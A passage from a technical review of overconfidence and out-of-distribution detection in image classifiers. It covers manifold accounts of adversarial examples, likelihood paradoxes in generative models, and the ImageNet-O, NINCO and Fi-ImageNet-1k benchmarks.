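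*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* objects that magnified inputs are a poor model of unfamiliar images in the first place. In one or two dimensions, magnifying a training example is the most obvious way to make an outlier. With images it is an odd one, and it isn't clear that a brighter handwritten digit should count as foreign at all. The paper describes a tendency in the opposite direction. Write $h$ for the outputs of the last hidden layer and $w_k$ for the weights of class $k$, ignoring constants. Then

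$$z_k = \|w_k\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between $w_k$ and $h$. The filters in a trained network respond to patterns that distinguish the training classes. A foreign image usually contains fewer of these patterns, or contains them in strange combinations, so $\|h\|$ is smaller and $h$ points less clearly towards any class. Both effects lower confidence. Magnifying an image makes $\|h\|$ larger instead.

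To observe this filtering, the researchers shrank MNIST digits to 9 by 9 black or white pixels and ran about 100 million random patterns through a network. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy, but all had digit-like features, similar to the traces of the target class in evolved fooling images.

They also estimated how much of the failure comes from extrapolation, where foreign images land in high-confidence regions beyond the training data. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five image collections and used the other four as foreign images. Softmax scores separated foreign images from familiar ones with an average AUROC of 88.4 percent. A density model fitted to $h$, which can also flag points beyond the training clusters, raised this to 92.6 percent. They attribute the 4.2-point gain to extrapolation and the remaining 7.4 points, up to a perfect score, to feature overlap,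 where a foreign image produces nearly the same $h$ as a training image.

The results behind these averages vary widely between collections. For CIFAR-100, overlap accounted for a loss of 17.5 points and extrapolation for 2.0. For Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, overlap accounted for 1.5 points and extrapolation for 9.7. The overlap figure is also a remainder, so any weakness in the density model inflates it. Still, the kind of extrapolation described in the ReLU theorem seems to account for only part of the problem with ordinary foreign images. The averages do not apply to fooling images, which are found by searching for exceptions.

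### Networks with normalization layers

Vision transformers contain layer normalization, which the ReLU theorem does not cover. For each input, this operation takes the numbers $h_1, \dots, h_d$ in a layer, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h)_i = \frac{h_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A learned scale and shift usually follow. Multiplying every $h_i$ by ten multiplies both the numerator and $\sigma$ by ten, so the result doesn't change. The last step of the proof fails because the logits along a ray $\alpha x$ approach fixed values instead of growing further apart.

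In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved a version of this for infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence. Without layer normalization, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. With one layer normalization anywhere in the network, the expected output stays bounded for every training set and every input. They also trained small networks on curves with one input and one output. Beyond the training data, the networks without layer normalization continued in a straight line, while those with it levelled off.

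The guarantee depends on the training process. Ziomek and colleagues show that some networks with layer normalization minimize the training loss but still have arbitrarily large outputs. Their theory also assumes squared error, which is standard for predicting numbers, whereas image classifiers usually minimize cross-entropy loss.

Layer normalization stops the logits from growing without limit, but it does not make confidence fall on None images, because bounded logits can still produce a confidence of nearly 1. Among a thousand classes, one class gets 99 percent as soon as its logit exceeds all the others by 11.5. In ViT-B/16, the vision transformer from the previous section, the final normalization layer outputs a vector of 768 numbers with a length of about 28 before the learned scaling. Weights of modest size can turn that into a gap of 11.5. The SPOOF attack fooled this network almost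 without exception, using only valid pixel values.

Small experiments and other theory both indicate that transformers behave differently from other networks but can still be overconfident far from the training data. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark for medical tables, includes a toy problem with two input numbers. The confidence of a plain network and a ResNet rose with distance from the data, while a transformer's rose in some directions and fell in others. In *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023) attribute overconfidence to the attention mechanism, which barely preserves distances between inputs when the inputs are unbounded.

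### What "off the manifold" can mean

Researchers often describe noise and adversarial examples as lying off the data manifold, a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible images. Photographs are thought to fill only this surface because their pixels constrain one another so strongly. Autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it, support this idea. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel note in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) that the list can be ten to a hundred times shorter than the image, and the rebuilt picture still looks very similar.

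The phrase "off the manifold" has at least three meanings. It can describe an image that could not occur as a photograph of anything, an image that could not occur as a photograph of one of the trained classes, or an image that has low density, which makes it possible but extremely rare. The first two meanings place the image outside the support of a distribution, which is the set of images that can occur under it. The first uses the distribution of all photographs, and the second uses the distribution of photographs of the trained classes.

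| Image | Outside the support of all photographs? | Outside the support of the trained classes? | Low density among photographs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random static | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cat photograph changed within 8/255, with "cat" on the list | Strictly yes, but a photograph is very close by | Strictly yes, but a cat photograph is very close by | Depends on how fast density falls off |
| A sharp photograph of verdigris | No | Yes | No |

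Whether the perturbed cat image lies in the support of the data depends largely on how strictly one reads "could occur". If the background pixels in a collection of digit images are always exactly black, any change to the background gives an image with probability zero. But cameras add random noise, so the support of all photographs has no sharp edge, and a slightly perturbed photograph may fall inside or outside it.

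The verdigris photograph is off the manifold only if the manifold consists of images of the trained classes. A detector of artificial-looking images would therefore not flag it. Its density under the true distribution of the trained classes would be zero, but nobody knows that distribution. Models fitted to samples only approximate it, and they may score a photograph from outside those classes quite differently.

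### Whether adversarial examples leave the manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether adversarial examples leave the manifold, using images whose manifold they knew exactly. A program drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly moved, sheared, scaled and rotated them, so every image on the manifold corresponds to some setting of the program. They attacked classifiers on 1,000 test images, allowing changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Then, keeping the font and letter fixed, they searched for the program setting that produced the closest match to each attacked image.

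The closest letter was almost always the original test image, and its distance was about the size of the perturbation, so the attack had moved the images off the manifold almost at right angles. For EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, Stutz and colleagues approximated the unknown manifold by a flat surface through the 50 nearest neighbours of each image and found the same pattern.

Random noise would also leave the manifold nearly at right angles, because in a space of 784 pixels a random direction has on average only about 6 percent of its squared length along a 50-dimensional surface. The measurements show where ordinary attacks end up, but they don't establish that the classifier is especially weak there.

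Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. To find them, Stutz and colleagues trained a generative model for each class and changed the model's input numbers rather than the pixels, much as Zhao and colleagues had done. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as an image that the classifier gets wrong although its original label is still the most probable one under the true distribution. The method produces changes that a person can recognize, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones.

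Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are just generalization errors, meaning mistakes a classifier makes on new examples of its own classes. By this account, a classifier that mislabels the upside-down bird has made an ordinary test error, and more varied training photographs should help. The evidence is strongest for the drawn letters and EMNIST, and weaker for Fashion-MNIST because the generated pictures were not close enough to real mistakes.

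Gilmer and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold of a toy dataset, and Stutz and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt that all adversarial examples leave the manifold. This is compatible with finding examples off the manifold, because a search over pixels and a search along the manifold end in different places. Generated attacks may also end between classes. *NatADiff* reports that its samples, when mapped using a ResNet-50's internal features, formed clusters between those of the true class and the target class. Such maps depend on the network that supplies the features, which here was the same kind of network as the one under attack.

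Shamir and colleagues offer an explanation of why the off-manifold examples are so close. In their dimpled manifold model, the image manifold is like a flat sheet floating halfway up a box, with cats and guacamole scattered over it. The boundary between the two classes lies almost flat along the sheet, rather than cutting upright through it as one might expect. Early in training, the boundary quickly moves close to the whole manifold, which they call clinging. It then slowly develops shallow dimples, passing below the cats and above the guacamole so that each ends up on the correct side.

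The shortest way across the boundary from any cat image is then straight down, a tiny distance off the sheet. The perturbation looks like noise because it points away from the sheet rather than towards pictures of guacamole. The model also implies that the vast spaces above and below the sheet contain None images, which the network labels as cats or guacamole although they look like neither. This would make fooling images the normal case off the manifold. Shamir and colleagues plotted both phases for a two-layer network trained on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three, and also reported experiments on natural images.

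In the main rival account, images contain non-robust features, which are patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the class. The best evidence for this is an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who altered training images so that one network mislabeled them, then trained a second network on the altered images with those wrong labels. All the pictures that looked like cats had the label "guacamole", and those that looked like guacamole had the label "cat", yet the second network did well on unaltered test images. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the second network should have learned nothing useful.

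Shamir and colleagues explain the result geometrically. The alteration moves every cat down and every guacamole up, through the first network's boundary. The second network fits a boundary to these shifted positions, and its dimples bring that boundary back to roughly where the first one was. Shamir and colleagues say this does not necessarily contradict the feature-based account. But the two accounts disagree about adversarial training, in which a network trains on adversarial examples with correct labels. According to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, this training mainly deepens the dimples, whereas in the feature-based account the network switches to different features.

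Goodfellow and colleagues stress that different networks often misclassify the same adversarial examples, which is harder to explain with the dimpled model. Real images have thousands of directions off the manifold, and two networks with different random starting weights could put their boundaries on different sides of the same image. An attack on one would then often fail on the other. Since attacks often transfer, the directions off the manifold must have something in common across networks, and shared features or shared linear weights would explain that more directly.

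*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) looks for the cause of adversarial vulnerability in classes that are hard to separate on the data manifold. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reviews the linear, geometric and feature-based explanations and describes the cause as an open question.

### Likelihood as a test of familiarity

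If confident errors come from unfamiliar images, one could train a separate model to estimate the density $p(x)$ of the training images, and refuse every image whose density is below a threshold. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether such models really give lower values to foreign images. Most of their experiments used Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image into a list of numbers that should follow a simple distribution $p_z$, usually a Gaussian. The density of the image is then exactly

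$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

The last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or compresses the space around $x$. Nalisnick and colleagues report the result in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

| Images | Bits per dimension, Glow trained on CIFAR-10 |
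|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 2.389 |
| Images of a single constant colour | 0.589 |

The model was trained on CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles, but it gave much higher likelihoods to house numbers, which were not in its training data, than to new CIFAR-10 pictures. The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits for an image with 3,072 values. Blank images had the highest likelihoods. A threshold that rejects low likelihoods would therefore reject CIFAR-10 pictures first.

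The result held for two other kinds of generative model, at every stage of training, and for the average of five separately trained flows. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images, so the effect isn't symmetrical. Hein and colleagues cite these findings as a reason to change the classifier's own training rather than add a density model. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) reproduced the effect with PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time.

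Nalisnick and colleagues explain the ranking by variance. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same average image, but the pixel values of SVHN's house numbers vary less around it. For a simplified flow, they derived an approximate formula in which lower variance around the same mean always gives a higher likelihood. The formula predicts that pulling all pixel values towards grey should raise the likelihood of any image, and they found that it did. The derivation assumes equal means and a flow that stretches space equally everywhere, so it is only suggestive for the other models.

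The centre of a distribution can have the highest density and still contain almost no data. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all samples from a standard Gaussian lie about 55 from the centre. The density at the centre is $e^{1536}$ times higher than at a typical sample, but the volume near the centre is so small that samples practically never fall there. The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes checking whether the likelihood is close to its usual value, which rejects values that are too high as well as too low. This caught the foreign images in several of the difficult cases, but a foreign image with an ordinary likelihood still passes.

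Other explanations concern which properties of an image raise its likelihood. Serrà and colleagues found that likelihood closely follows how well an image compresses, so simple images score highly whatever they show. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports the same for recordings of brain activity, where completely flat signals got the highest likelihood. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, attributes this to likelihood training being most sensitive to the directions in which the data vary least. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues that the density has a sharp peak around simple images, which vary in only a few directions and therefore fill a negligible volume. It proposes accepting an image only if its likelihood is high and the model's images can vary in many directions around it. These explanations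 overlap a lot, and all fit the high score of blank images.

*Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) attributes part of the problem to the simple distribution $p_z$ that the designer chooses. A cause like this would make the problem easier to fix, but the problem persisted as models improved. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared flows of different sizes trained on photographs of faces and found no strong link between how well they modelled the faces and how well they detected CIFAR-10 images. In a simpler example, making the density model worse steadily improved detection. The paper also found that a diffusion transformer, a much newer kind of image generator, can fail badly at detection.

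Researchers were still proposing corrections in 2026. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five earlier ones, including ratios of two likelihoods and adjustments for complexity, and criticizes them for reducing the model to one or a few numbers. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) perturbs each image before the flow scores it, with stronger perturbations for images that less resemble a stored bank of familiar ones. This restores the expected ranking even when the flow receives only meaningless noise in place of the image, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the comparison with the stored images.

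*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that likelihood is the best possible detector if the foreign images are uniformly distributed. The best test compares an image's likelihood under the familiar and foreign distributions. A uniform foreign distribution gives every image the same likelihood, so only the likelihood under the familiar distribution affects the result. Uniformly distributed images are random static, so a likelihood threshold suits that kind of None image if the density model is good. The proof does not apply to house numbers, blank images or verdigris, which are not uniformly distributed.

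Järve and colleagues also fitted the density model to the internal features of a ResNet-18 instead of to pixels, to see whether pixels were the problem. This should reduce the influence of brightness and compressibility, but it cannot remove feature overlap. If a photograph of verdigris produces the same features as a photograph of a listed object, any density computed from those features gives both images the same score.

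## Ordinary photographs of things outside the label set

In everyday use, most None images are probably neither static nor evolved patterns. They are clear photographs of things that nobody put on the classifier's list, such as verdigris. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 2,000 photographs of this kind in ImageNet-O, which they believe was the first set of None images gathered specifically for ImageNet classifiers. (Its companion, ImageNet-A, contains hard photographs of listed things.)

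### From ImageNet-22K to ImageNet-O

Earlier tests took their None images from collections made for other purposes, such as close-ups of textures and pictures of places, or used synthetic blobs. Hendrycks and colleagues object that these images differ from ImageNet photographs in many ways besides their subject. A detector can pass such a test by detecting a different style of picture, even if it can't detect that an object is outside the label set.

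They wanted new subjects in photographs that otherwise looked the same, so they turned to ImageNet-22K, the much larger collection to which ImageNet-1K belongs. It has roughly 21,000 classes and 14 million images, and many papers call it ImageNet-21K. They proceeded in three steps:

1. Remove the ImageNet-1K classes.
2. Run a ResNet-50 on the remaining images and keep those that it assigns to an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence.
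3. Select clear, high-quality images by hand.

Graduate students spent several months on the manual work for the two datasets. They memorized the class lists because many photographs contain more than one object. The test uses only 200 of the thousand ImageNet-1K classes. Besides verdigris, the unlisted subjects include the photosphere (the visible surface of the sun) and *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which looks a little like triceratops, a listed class.

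### Scoring a detector

A detector needs an anomaly score, a number that should be higher for None images than for ordinary ones. Hendrycks and colleagues use the negative of the classifier's confidence:

$$a(x) = -\max_k p_k(x)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score in 2017, and it is still the usual baseline, known as maximum softmax probability. If a classifier gives an image of verdigris a confidence of 0.99 and an ordinary photograph of a broom 0.60, their anomaly scores are −0.99 and −0.60, so the broom counts as more anomalous.

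To evaluate the score, one sorts all test images from most to least anomalous and flags everything above some cut-off. Precision is the share of flagged images that are None images, and recall is the share of None images that are flagged. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) averages precision over all levels of recall. If there are $n$ None images and the $i$-th of them sits at position $r_i$ in the sorted list, a common way to compute it is

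$$\text{AUPR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{i}{r_i}$$

Take twelve photographs, two of which are None images.

| Positions of the two None images | Precision at each | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/1 and 2/2 | 100% |
| 2 and 5 | 1/2 and 2/5 | 45% |
| 11 and 12 | 1/11 and 2/12 | 12.9% |

If a large collection is ranked at random, about one flagged image in six is a None image wherever the cut-off lies, so the chance level is 16.67 percent. With only twelve images, random orders average about 33 percent, because a single None image near the top raises the value a lot. ImageNet-O has the same proportions, with 2,000 None images and the 10,000 validation photographs of the 200 classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues report the same chance level. The lowest possible value, with every None image ranked below every ordinary one, is about 8.8 percent.

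The chance level depends on this mixture. With 2,000 ordinary photographs instead of 10,000, it would be 50 percent, so AUPR values from tests with different proportions are not comparable.

Most later papers instead report the false positive rate at 95 percent true positive rate (FPR@95). This is the share of None images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95 percent of the ordinary images. Lower is better, and a random score would give an FPR@95 of 95 percent.

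### Original results on ImageNet-O

Hendrycks and colleagues computed the AUPR of the confidence baseline for more than two dozen networks, including the following.

| Classifier | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.23% |
| AlexNet | 15.44% |
| DenseNet-121 | 16.11% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.20% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.00% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 20.51% |
| Res2Net-152 (v1b) | 23.90% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 24.8% |

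The confidence of the networks in the upper half of the table gave almost no information about whether a photograph showed something in the label set. Larger networks and newer designs did better, but the best result was only about eight points above chance.

Other scores did not help much. The largest logit did slightly worse than the largest softmax output on average across more than ten models. A network with an extra branch trained to estimate its own confidence scored 14.3 percent. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on Places365, a collection of scenes, lowered its AUPR to 14.88 percent, while pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised it to 21.86 percent.

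These figures are history. They describe networks from 2021 or earlier, nearly all trained on ImageNet-1K alone.

### Filtering against one classifier

The images in ImageNet-O were chosen partly with a ResNet-50, so the dataset may make that network look worse than equally good classifiers. Suppose classifiers A and B are each confident about 10 percent of all None images, and their errors are independent. On a test set of only the images that fool A, A fails on every image and B on 10 percent, so B looks far better even though the two are equally good.

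The errors of real networks are not independent. AlexNet and ResNet-18 were not used to filter the images, yet both scored lower than ResNet-50. So the images exploit weaknesses that many networks share, as Hendrycks and colleagues conclude. These results do not rule out a smaller bias against ResNet-50.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues ran eight ImageNet classifiers on many sets of None images. One set came from *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), which also drew on ImageNet-21K but whose classes were chosen by hand. ImageNet-O was harder than ImageNet-OOD for the ResNet-50, with an FPR@95 of 69.2 percent compared with 64.1 percent, but easier for six of the seven other classifiers. This pattern suggests that ImageNet-O's filter picked out some weaknesses peculiar to ResNet-50, although the two sets also differ in other ways.

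The filter may also favour some detectors. It selected images for their high softmax confidence, so a detector that ignores confidence has an advantage over the baseline. A large gain over the baseline on ImageNet-O may therefore shrink on images chosen without the filter.

### Listed objects in sets of None images

A more damaging problem is that many supposed None images contain a listed object. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet-1K and excluded unclear cases from the count.

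| Test set | Share showing a listed object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

They distinguish two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, the supposedly foreign class is the same as a listed class or part of one. ImageNet-O, for example, includes pickles and analytical balances, although "cucumber" and "scale" are ImageNet-1K classes. In incidental contamination, the named subject is foreign but the picture also shows something from a listed class, such as a plate next to a table knife. The audit covered all thousand ImageNet-1K classes, whereas the original ImageNet-O test used 200, so some of the 20.2 percent may have been harmless in that test.

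Contamination limits how well even a perfect detector can score. If a fifth of the images show listed objects, a detector that accepts exactly the right images will have an FPR of 20 percent. Contamination also penalizes better classifiers. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a photograph of a flying fox has oranges in the background, and "orange" is a listed class. A vision transformer recognized the oranges with enough confidence to pass the threshold, so the test counted an error. A ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey", but the test counted this as a success because the confidence was below the threshold.

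Much of the apparent difficulty of these sets came from their labels. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their samples, error rates fell, in some cases by more than half. Rozumnyi and colleagues repeated the comparison with EVA02-L, a much stronger classifier. With the best detector for each set, its average FPR@95 over eleven sets fell from 22.6 percent on the full versions to 12.2 percent on the cleaned samples. It fell from 18.0 to 12.3 percent on ImageNet-O and from 40.2 to 15.1 percent on Species.

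### NINCO

Removing bad images from old sets leaves small samples, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also built a new set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). It contains 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes are species of animals, plants or fungi, and the others include dishes, household objects and scenes.

NINCO's creators interpreted the ImageNet-1K labels broadly, because each label consists of several keywords and many training photographs fit only some of them. The orangutan class, for example, lists the Latin name of the Bornean species but also the plain word "orangutan", so Sumatran orangutans could not go into the dataset. The northern elephant seal was eligible because it does not fit any of the keywords for the sea lion class.

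The three researchers then inspected every image by eye. To help them remember the thousand classes, they displayed the five that a vision transformer ranked highest for each image. They discarded an image if an object from any of the thousand classes was even partly visible, or if they could not tell. They could still have overlooked an object whose class was not among the five displayed, but this method seems much safer than relying on class names.

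Bitterwolf and colleagues chose varied and difficult classes for NINCO, and they point out that nobody could draw a random sample of things outside the label set. An FPR of 20 percent on NINCO is therefore useful for comparing detectors, but it does not predict how often errors will occur on images from a camera in a particular factory or street. For the same reason, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting results for each class as well as the average.

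### Near and far images

Researchers call a None image "near" if it resembles the images of a listed class and "far" if it does not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) provides standard tests at ImageNet scale. Papers that use them usually count NINCO and SSB-hard as near, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21K classes, according to *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026).

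Detection results differ greatly between the two groups. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) tested a ResNet-50 with ReAct, a method that caps unusually strong activations before scoring an image. The AUROC was about 73 percent on SSB-hard and 82 percent on NINCO, compared with 92 percent on Textures and 95 percent on iNaturalist. Contamination explains part of the low score on SSB-hard but not the one on NINCO, where the researchers had checked every image.

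One can see why near images are harder by looking at how the strongest detectors work. Many of them use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features are from those of each class. As before, let $h(x)$ be the outputs of the last hidden layer. From the training images, one computes the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features typically vary within a class. The distance is

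$$d_c(x) = (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

The detector abstains if the smallest $d_c(x)$ over all classes exceeds a threshold. Unlike softmax confidence, this distance can be large for every class at once.

However, this detector can only reject images whose features are unusual. Bitterwolf and colleagues combined it with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of ordinary photographs, the combination rejected all the plain black, white and grey images, but its error rates on some NINCO classes were very high.

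| Class in NINCO | Listed look-alike | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 98% |
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 91% |
| Donut | Bagel | 84% |
| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 73% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 69% |

Most people would have trouble with the seal and the spider, but not with the donut. These failures probably come from the feature overlap described in the previous section. Training rewards a classifier with one label for sea lions for ignoring differences among them, but not for representing what distinguishes them from fur seals, so it may lose those details too. The pictures contain enough information to tell the two animals apart. A vision transformer that had ImageNet-21K's separate label "fur seal" used it for 92 percent of the fur seals and called only 6 percent of them sea lions.

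Far images are not always easy either. With a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black, white and grey image, which is a serious fault in a system whose camera might fail. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced such errors to the length of the vector $h(x)$. A blank image produces weak activations and so a short vector, which for many networks ends up at a small distance from some class. Their remedy is to divide each vector by its length before computing the averages and distances:

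$$\hat{h}(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\|h(x)\|_2}$$

They checked this on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image from *In or Out?*, treating each kind as one test, which a detector failed if it accepted more than 10 percent of the images. With a SwinV2 transformer, the original method failed 10 of the 17 tests and the corrected one failed none. With a transformer pretrained using CLIP, the original method failed 14 and the corrected one again failed none. Nobody optimized these images to get past the detector, so they are not fooling images.

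The correction also reduced errors on near images but did not eliminate them. On NINCO, it lowered the SwinV2 network's FPR@95 from 58.2 to 31.3 percent.

High scores on far images can also be misleading. *ImageNet-OOD* reports that many modern detectors respond more to covariate shift (changes in how pictures look rather than what they show) than to new classes. Many newer algorithms no longer outperformed older ones on the paper's images, which avoid unnecessary changes of style.

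### Training data that includes the foreign classes

The most accurate ImageNet classifiers have usually been trained on more than ImageNet-1K, so it is unclear which images are new to them. The photographs in ImageNet-O come from ImageNet-22K, and a network pretrained on it may have been trained on the same pictures with their correct labels. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advise training only on ImageNet-1K and warn that the test becomes trivial otherwise.

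Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised the AUPR of their own ResNet-50 by less than six points, and the network still ranked most ImageNet-O images poorly. After pretraining, they had fine-tuned it to use the ImageNet-1K labels, so it could no longer output the label "verdigris". The transformer that accepted 98 percent of the fur seals had also been pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

With better detectors, pretraining makes a much larger difference. Müller and Hein tested several networks with and without it. On NINCO, their method had an FPR@95 of 43.0 percent with a ConvNeXtV2-L trained on ImageNet-1K alone and 18.4 percent with one also pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

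Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether such gains come from familiarity with the foreign classes. If so, pretraining should help most on the NINCO classes that also appear in ImageNet-21K. They found no substantial difference between those classes and the others. Broad pretraining thus seems to help by producing more detailed features in general, not by teaching the model particular foreign classes. This is only one comparison, and it doesn't settle the question for ImageNet-O or SSB-hard, whose images all come from ImageNet-21K.

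Someone choosing a classifier for practical use has no reason to avoid pretraining. It is an unfair advantage, though, in a test of how a network reacts to a kind of object it has never seen, because the network may have seen that kind of object during pretraining. The test therefore shows little when the network was trained on 21,000 classes, and even less when it was trained on over a billion web images whose contents nobody has checked.

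### Results from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Müller and Hein reported an FPR@95 of 18.4 percent on NINCO, which they called a new state of the art. The confidence baseline on the same network had an FPR@95 of 38.7 percent. Their best average FPR@95 over the five OpenOOD sets was 17.7 percent, with EVA02-L.

Rozumnyi and colleagues published newer figures in September 2026, with a new set of None images, also called Fi-ImageNet-1k. The table gives FPR@95 for five of their classifiers.

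| Classifier | Training data | ImageNet-O | NINCO | SSB-hard | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 69.2% | 59.4% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 31.9% | 24.2% | 49.9% | 69.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | Self-supervised pretraining, then ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-1K | 22.7% | 17.0% | 41.8% | 67.8% |
| EVA02-L | Self-supervised pretraining, then ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-1K | 18.0% | 16.9% | 33.1% | 65.0% |
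| DINOv3-7B | About 1.7 billion images without labels, then ImageNet-1K for the last layer | 30.6% | 18.1% | 51.4% | 64.4% |

Self-supervised pretraining means learning from images without class labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture.

The figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from whichever of 21 detectors did best on that set, while a user would have to pick one detector in advance. The progress since 2025 may also be smaller than it looks. Müller and Hein's method with EVA02-L had an FPR of 18.6 percent on NINCO in their own paper and 16.9 percent in the newer one. The newer test removed mislabeled and ambiguous photographs from the ordinary images, which probably allowed a stricter threshold.

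Fi-ImageNet-1k takes its None images from the ImageNet-1K validation set itself, the reverse of the contamination problem. A relabeling project had reviewed all 50,000 validation photographs and could not assign 2,597 of them to any listed class. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two annotators examine each of these, using image searches and a language model's description, with a third annotator for disagreements. The annotators could name an unlisted subject in 655 photographs. Another 962 did show a listed class, and the remaining 980 stayed ambiguous. Among the 655 are a photograph of a tayra, a South American relative of the weasel, labeled "weasel", and one of a cloudy sky labeled "wool".

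The best of 30 classifiers accepted 64.4 percent of these photographs. The best vision-language model accepted about 51 percent, even when given a list of names outside the label set. With 655 images, the sampling error is up to about four percentage points, far too small to explain the difference from the NINCO results.

These images are an extreme case, because the people who built ImageNet had already mislabeled each one. The training photographs were collected and checked in a similar way, so they probably include similar mistakes, which may also help explain the high error rates. A classifier that confidently labels a tayra "weasel" may have learned to do so from mislabeled training photographs.

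## Recognizable images outside the norm ball

Unlike a photograph of verdigris, a photograph of a stingray has a correct label if "stingray" is one of the classifier's classes. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows a stingray that ResNeXt-50 labels "volcano" with 87.8 percent confidence, while "stingray" gets 3 percent. Nobody altered the photograph, and it is not a small change to an image whose label was already known.

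Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, give a definition that covers such cases. Let $O$ be the set of images that people can label, $o(x)$ the label they give and $f(x)$ the classifier's answer. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

$$\{x \in O : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

The definition contains no distance, so ordinary adversarial examples inside a norm ball also qualify. It also does not specify how to determine $o(x)$. Inside a small ball, the label comes from the image at the centre. Outside it, an attacker can collect photographs that people have tagged, transform a labeled photograph in a way that should not change what it shows, or ask a generative model for a picture of a chosen class. A tag that someone has checked is good evidence of what a picture shows, but a request to a generative model is much weaker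 evidence because the model may not produce the requested class.

### Selecting photographs for ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, the companion to ImageNet-O, entirely by selecting photographs. It has 7,500 photographs in 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes. They chose classes that a classifier should be able to tell apart, such as Persian cat and candle, and avoided groups that overlap, such as bee and honeycomb.

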